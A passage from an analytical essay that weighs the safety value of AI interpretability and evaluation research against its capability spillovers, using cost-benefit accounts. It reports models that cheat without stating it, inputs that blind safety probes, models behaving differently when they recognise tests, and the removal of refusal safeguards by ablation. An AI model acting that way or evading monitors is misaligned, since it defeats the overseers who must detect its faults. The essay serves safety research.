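False reassurance occurs 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), when the test misses a dangerous model and the developer then takes risks worth 100 units. The total is assumed to be the same for the public benchmark. Break-ins like those of 2026 mostly fall outside H, as sycophancy does, and belong in a separate entry. Direct harm here covers only the small chance that an evaluation itself goes catastrophically wrong.

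The signs differ mainly because the private result is tied to a decision, while the public one helps everybody build better agents. The private test would also do net harm if its result raised the developer's chance of acting by less than about 18 percentage points. If a law required all five developers to add protection above a certain score, raising their chance of acting by 50 points instead of 5, the public benchmark would remove 87 units overall.

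Christiano's argument could also reverse the result for the benchmark. If slower progress later offsets half of the benchmark's acceleration, the total falls from 22 units to about 8. If much better public understanding of AI would cut H by a fifth, which is one reading of his "tens of percent", the benchmark would then break even by supplying a little over 1% of that understanding. A widely used benchmark might well supply that much, but the hundredth benchmark of programming ability probably wouldn't.

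## The account for interpretability

Critics of interpretability research suspect that engineers who know how a model works can build a more capable one. This has been true of other machines. An investigator can check whether it is true of AI by looking at whether later models' designs drew on particular interpretability findings.

### Induction heads

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through attention. Each attention head compares the current word with the earlier ones and takes information from those that match best. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Harry" and makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. Olsson's team argued that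 induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, because a text 32 times as long requires about a thousand times as many comparisons (32² = 1,024). State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but they used to be worse than transformers at predicting text. To investigate why, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues gave existing state space models an artificial task that an induction head solves easily, and the models got at most 36% of the answers right. The team then designed H3, which solved the task. It has one component that stores recent words and another that compares words by multiplying signals together.

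In early 2023 Michael Poli and colleagues introduced Hyena, a successor to H3 that they also tested on recall tasks. On texts of about 2,000 words, Hyena matched transformers with 20% less training compute. Its replacement for attention ran twice as fast as well-optimised attention on texts of about 8,000 words, and a hundred times as fast on texts of 64,000.

Induction heads did influence this work. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon, 2023) quotes Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who reported that two capability papers cited induction heads as a core motivation and that the papers' authors had confirmed it. But the finding may not have been necessary for the work. Researchers had tested neural networks on similar recall tasks for years, so somebody would probably have noticed this weakness in state space models before long.

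It is also unclear whether the leading developers adopted the design, since most of them keep their architectures secret. Hyena's best-known descendants model DNA rather than language. However, H3 also led to Mamba, a state space model, and by 2025 some Chinese language models combined a few attention layers with related layers that need less computation.

Compute-equivalent gain gives a rough upper figure for the acceleration. If effective computing power grows tenfold each year, then:

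compute-equivalent gain = 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

time equivalent = 365 × log₁₀(1.25) = 35 days

An investigator might estimate a 10% chance that frontier models gained this much from the H3 line of work, and a 20% chance that the gain depended on the discovery of induction heads. The expected acceleration would then be 0.7 days (35 × 0.1 × 0.2). If both chances were 50%, it would be about nine days.

### Attention and memory

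A second chain began with the question of why models start to write nonsense when software discards the oldest words in a long text to save memory. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that many attention heads place most of their attention on the first few words, even when those words are irrelevant. A head's attention has to add up to 100%, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no word is useful. If the first word takes 90% and the software discards it, the remaining words receive ten times as much attention as before.

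Xiao's team kept the first four tokens (words or parts of words) along with the most recent ones. Models could then process 4 million tokens without breaking down, up to 22 times as fast as with a method that recomputed the recent text at every step. That method is unusually slow, so the 22-fold gain overstates the practical benefit. The models still couldn't use the text that the software had discarded.

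Another group had published a very similar fix about a month earlier, so Xiao's paper probably brought the idea forward by weeks at most. The idea did reach a frontier developer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of models released openly in 2025, each head can assign part of its attention to nothing.

In related research closer to mechanistic interpretability, Wenhao Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that fewer than 5% of attention heads are mainly responsible for retrieving facts from far back in a text. DuoAttention, a method published later that year, keeps the full text in memory only for heads of this kind. It cut the memory required for long texts by a factor of up to 2.55.

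These examples show that looking inside models can help engineers improve them. But Xiao's team was trying to make models more efficient, so its result is not a side effect of safety research. Mckernon stretches the category further by including DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training text. It did this by comparing hundreds of training runs, without needing to understand how any model worked internally.

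### Interpretability in training

Developers have started to use interpretability during training. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, wants engineers to design models deliberately instead of retraining them and hoping they improve. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire expects the tools to help people debug models and discover better and more efficient training methods, which would also advance capabilities.

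According to the research institute Ai2, Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains from training. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes detecting cheating with probes, which are small programs that look for patterns in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes. Goodfire has also used probes to reward a model during training, and reported that this roughly halved the model's false statements.

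*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes Anthropic's use of such tools on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8. During training, Anthropic's researchers found cases where the model seemed to be thinking about how a grader would score it, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading.

None of this work quantifies the gain in general capability. The most likely gain is time saved on debugging. Anthropic discarded three days of training and froze changes to training tasks for a month, which shows how disruptive faulty tasks can be. A tool that found such faults immediately might have saved several days, though ordinary tests and monitors that read the model's written reasoning might have found many of them too.

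Frontier developers want these tools. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's leaders spoke with the company several times over the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand the security breaches. The price shows that interpretability has commercial value, but not that it makes models more capable, since preventing another breach is also worth a lot to OpenAI.

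Goodfire is also one of four outside organisations that assess safety from within OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to avoid offending it, so OpenAI's rules for assessors on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods matter a great deal here.

### Training a model to pass the check

Using an interpretability tool in training can ruin it as a check. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by cheating in ways the probe misses, and training reinforces both.

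In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model for stating in its written reasoning that it intended to cheat, and it learned to cheat without writing about it. Activations can also mislead a monitor. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues constructed inputs that cut a probe's detection of harmful requests from 100% to zero, while the model still complied about 90% of the time. Because they changed the inputs rather than the training, the experiment shows that evasion is possible but not how often training would produce it.

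A developer can look for evasion by reserving a second probe that plays no part in training. For example, suppose that a model cheats in 10% of tasks and that each probe detects 90% of the cheating, so each raises an alarm in 9% of tasks. After training, the first probe's alarms fall to 1% of tasks but the reserved probe's fall only to 6%. If the reserved probe still works as well as before, then:

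true rate of cheating = 6% ÷ 0.9 = 6.7%

share the first probe detects = 1 ÷ 6.7 = 15%

With the first probe alone, the developer would have estimated that cheating had fallen by about 90%, when it had fallen by only a third. The reserved probe could also miss cheating if both probes rely on the same pattern, so the developer should choose two that work differently.

Using a tool only to find bad training examples puts less pressure on the model, because its reward doesn't depend on the tool. But a developer who keeps changing the data until the tool finds nothing may produce a model whose faults the tool can't detect. The account should therefore assume that a tool provides less protection the more often developers use it to guide training.

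### What the tools do now

Interpretability has already corrected a misleading safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers identified the pattern of activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it as the model ran, which raised the rate of misbehaviour to about 8%. Changing a model's activity can disturb it in other ways, so 8% is only a rough estimate of how often it would misbehave outside a test.

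The formula used for evaluations can put a value on this. Suppose detection has fallen from 80% to 40% because models recognise tests, and interpretability tools restore it to 70%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the tools remove 9 units per model (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 300).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into words. The method trains two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training reduces the difference between the original and reconstructed activations, on the theory that a good reconstruction requires an informative description.

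Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents that could use the method were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

The descriptions can still be false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the two copies can develop a private code, in which an untrue statement helps the second copy reconstruct the activation. To test individual claims, the researchers reversed each one and checked whether the reconstruction changed. It did for only about 2% of the prominent, specific claims. A good reconstruction therefore gives little reason to believe the rest, though they aren't necessarily false.

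In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh objects that such tools neither explain the mechanism nor provide a trustworthy monitor, because the describing model might invent the thoughts people are looking for. The objection is fair if developers act on a description alone, but it matters less if they treat the description as a lead and confirm it another way. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* adds training for factual accuracy to reduce unsupported claims.

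In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from the long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn activations into text are the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

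The change came partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. The team also has to investigate real misbehaviour, such as cyberattacks and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Nanda and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier.

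Interpretability can also do direct harm. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single pattern of activity stopped 13 openly available chat models from refusing harmful requests. But people could already remove those safeguards with a little extra training, so most of this harm belongs in the baseline.

### Will capability gains come first?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports interpretability research but thinks it may become dangerous if it succeeds. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He expected that if the field became good enough to make a real difference to safety, it would come across serious capability gains first, and would need to start working in private before finding them.

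This could happen if safety depends on deep understanding. Researchers who knew exactly how a model plans could better detect a plan to deceive them, but they might also see how to make the model plan better. The recent tools are some evidence against this, since they exposed hidden problems in commercial models that no one understood as a whole. But the tools are not yet a primary line of defence, so the field hasn't reached the stage Soares described.

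In the same debate, a sceptic asked for one major advance in AI that interpretability had decisively influenced. Someone offered Hyena, a weak example because its designers might have developed it without the research on induction heads. There is still no clear public example, though a company that had one would have good reason to keep it secret.

The past may be a poor guide, however. A reply to Soares notes that researchers have mostly improved models by trying many small changes. These experiments cost more as models become more expensive, so researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas.

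Other people welcome some capability gains from interpretability. If interpretable models are more useful, companies will have a reason to keep them interpretable. Otherwise, they may switch to any design that works slightly better, even if nobody can follow its reasoning. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei expects demand from businesses that must explain their decisions, such as mortgage lenders, and says Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from this. But an explanation that satisfies a lender's regulator may be useless for detecting deception.

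Capability and interpretability can improve together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata retrained an old image-recognition network with newer design features that help deep networks learn. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%, although the network's size and training data stayed the same. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, also estimates that most neurons in modern language models have one main function.

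*Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Even if Cammarata is right, the experiment shows only that changes made to improve learning can make a network easier to understand, not that understanding a network makes it more capable.

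### Whether to publish

A researcher with a new finding can publish it immediately, publish it later or share it privately. The researcher can also choose a safer topic before starting.

One argument for publishing is that tools improve when thousands of people use, criticise and repair them. Publication also exposes mistakes, as happened in the audit of activation descriptions. A participant in the 2023 debate would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then easily look inside their models. At Gan's values, the tools would have to remove more than a third of the total hazard to justify that acceleration (6 × 0.017 ÷ 0.288 = 35%).

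Soares proposes a network of researchers from different organisations who share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He accepts that secrecy slows research, and thinks it is much more important to stop publishing direct capability work. Others have suggested confidentiality agreements and lists of trusted people. Such a network would be hard to run inside companies that build frontier models, because a finding kept from the public may still reach the company's own capability researchers.

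Another risk is that only cautious people hold back, so those who worry least make the fastest progress. Delaying publication avoids some of these problems because safety teams can use a finding before rivals copy it, but it helps little if another group is about to publish the same thing.

Mckernon suggests choosing topics that are less likely to advance capabilities. Studying what a model values may be safer than studying how it plans, because developers could use knowledge of its planning to improve it. Helping people understand AI may be safer than helping AI understand itself, but the second distinction is becoming harder to maintain because many new interpretability tools are AI models.

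Let *B* be the safety benefit of publishing and *A* the harm from acceleration. If private sharing keeps a share *k* of the benefit and a share *l* of the acceleration leaks out anyway, private sharing is better when:

A × (1 − l) > B × (1 − k)

As with a safety fund, the estimate must account for the share that would have leaked anyway. For induction heads, the expected acceleration of 0.7 days amounts to about 4 units of harm at the 5.5 units a day used for evaluations. If a fifth would have leaked even under secrecy, secrecy would have avoided about 3 units. In Gan's 25% scenario, safety research removes that much hazard in less than half a day. Many later interpretability studies built on induction heads, so publishing the work was almost certainly right.

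The answer could change if frontier models had gained the full 35 days and the finding had been essential. Secrecy would then have avoided 154 units, equal to about 19 days of safety research. Nobody could have known this in 2022, but a researcher could have asked whether the finding suggested an obvious way to improve models. Physicists faced a clearer case in 1940, when Enrico Fermi agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite was suitable for a nuclear reactor. One participant in the 2023 debate recommended this kind of caution about specific findings, but saw no reason to treat all interpretability research as dangerous.

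### Past and future effects

The account for the whole field needs one column for what the field has done so far and others for what it might do. The entries below are illustrative and use Gan's 25% scenario. The past column contains four model audits at 9 units each and two days of acceleration, including the 0.7 days from induction heads.

In the first future, useful safety tools arrive before any large capability gain. They remove as much hazard as a month of safety research does and bring AI forward by 15 days, mainly by making debugging easier. In the second, which is based on Soares's worry, a discovery brings AI forward by 60 days and the tools arrive too late to deliver more than half their benefit. False reassurance cancels a fifth of the benefit in both futures.

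| Entry | Up to 2026 | Future: safety tools first | Future: capability first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard removed | −36 | −248 | −124 |
| Direct harm | +1 | +10 | +10 |
| Acceleration | +11 | +83 | +330 |
| False reassurance | +7 | +50 | +25 |
| **Total** | **−17** | **−105** | **+241** |

About nine-tenths of the field's effects, both good and bad, are still to come, so its good record so far is weak evidence about whether it will do net good. A funder deciding what to support now should leave past effects out of the account, because no decision can change them.

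On these figures, further research lowers risk on average if the chance that capability gains come first is below about 30% (105 ÷ (105 + 241)). A funder could improve those odds by choosing projects within the field. A monitor that developers keep out of training can reveal hidden misbehaviour while giving engineers little help in building a stronger model. Work on a general theory of how networks learn might eventually do more for safety, but it would also be the most likely to lead to the discovery that Soares fears.
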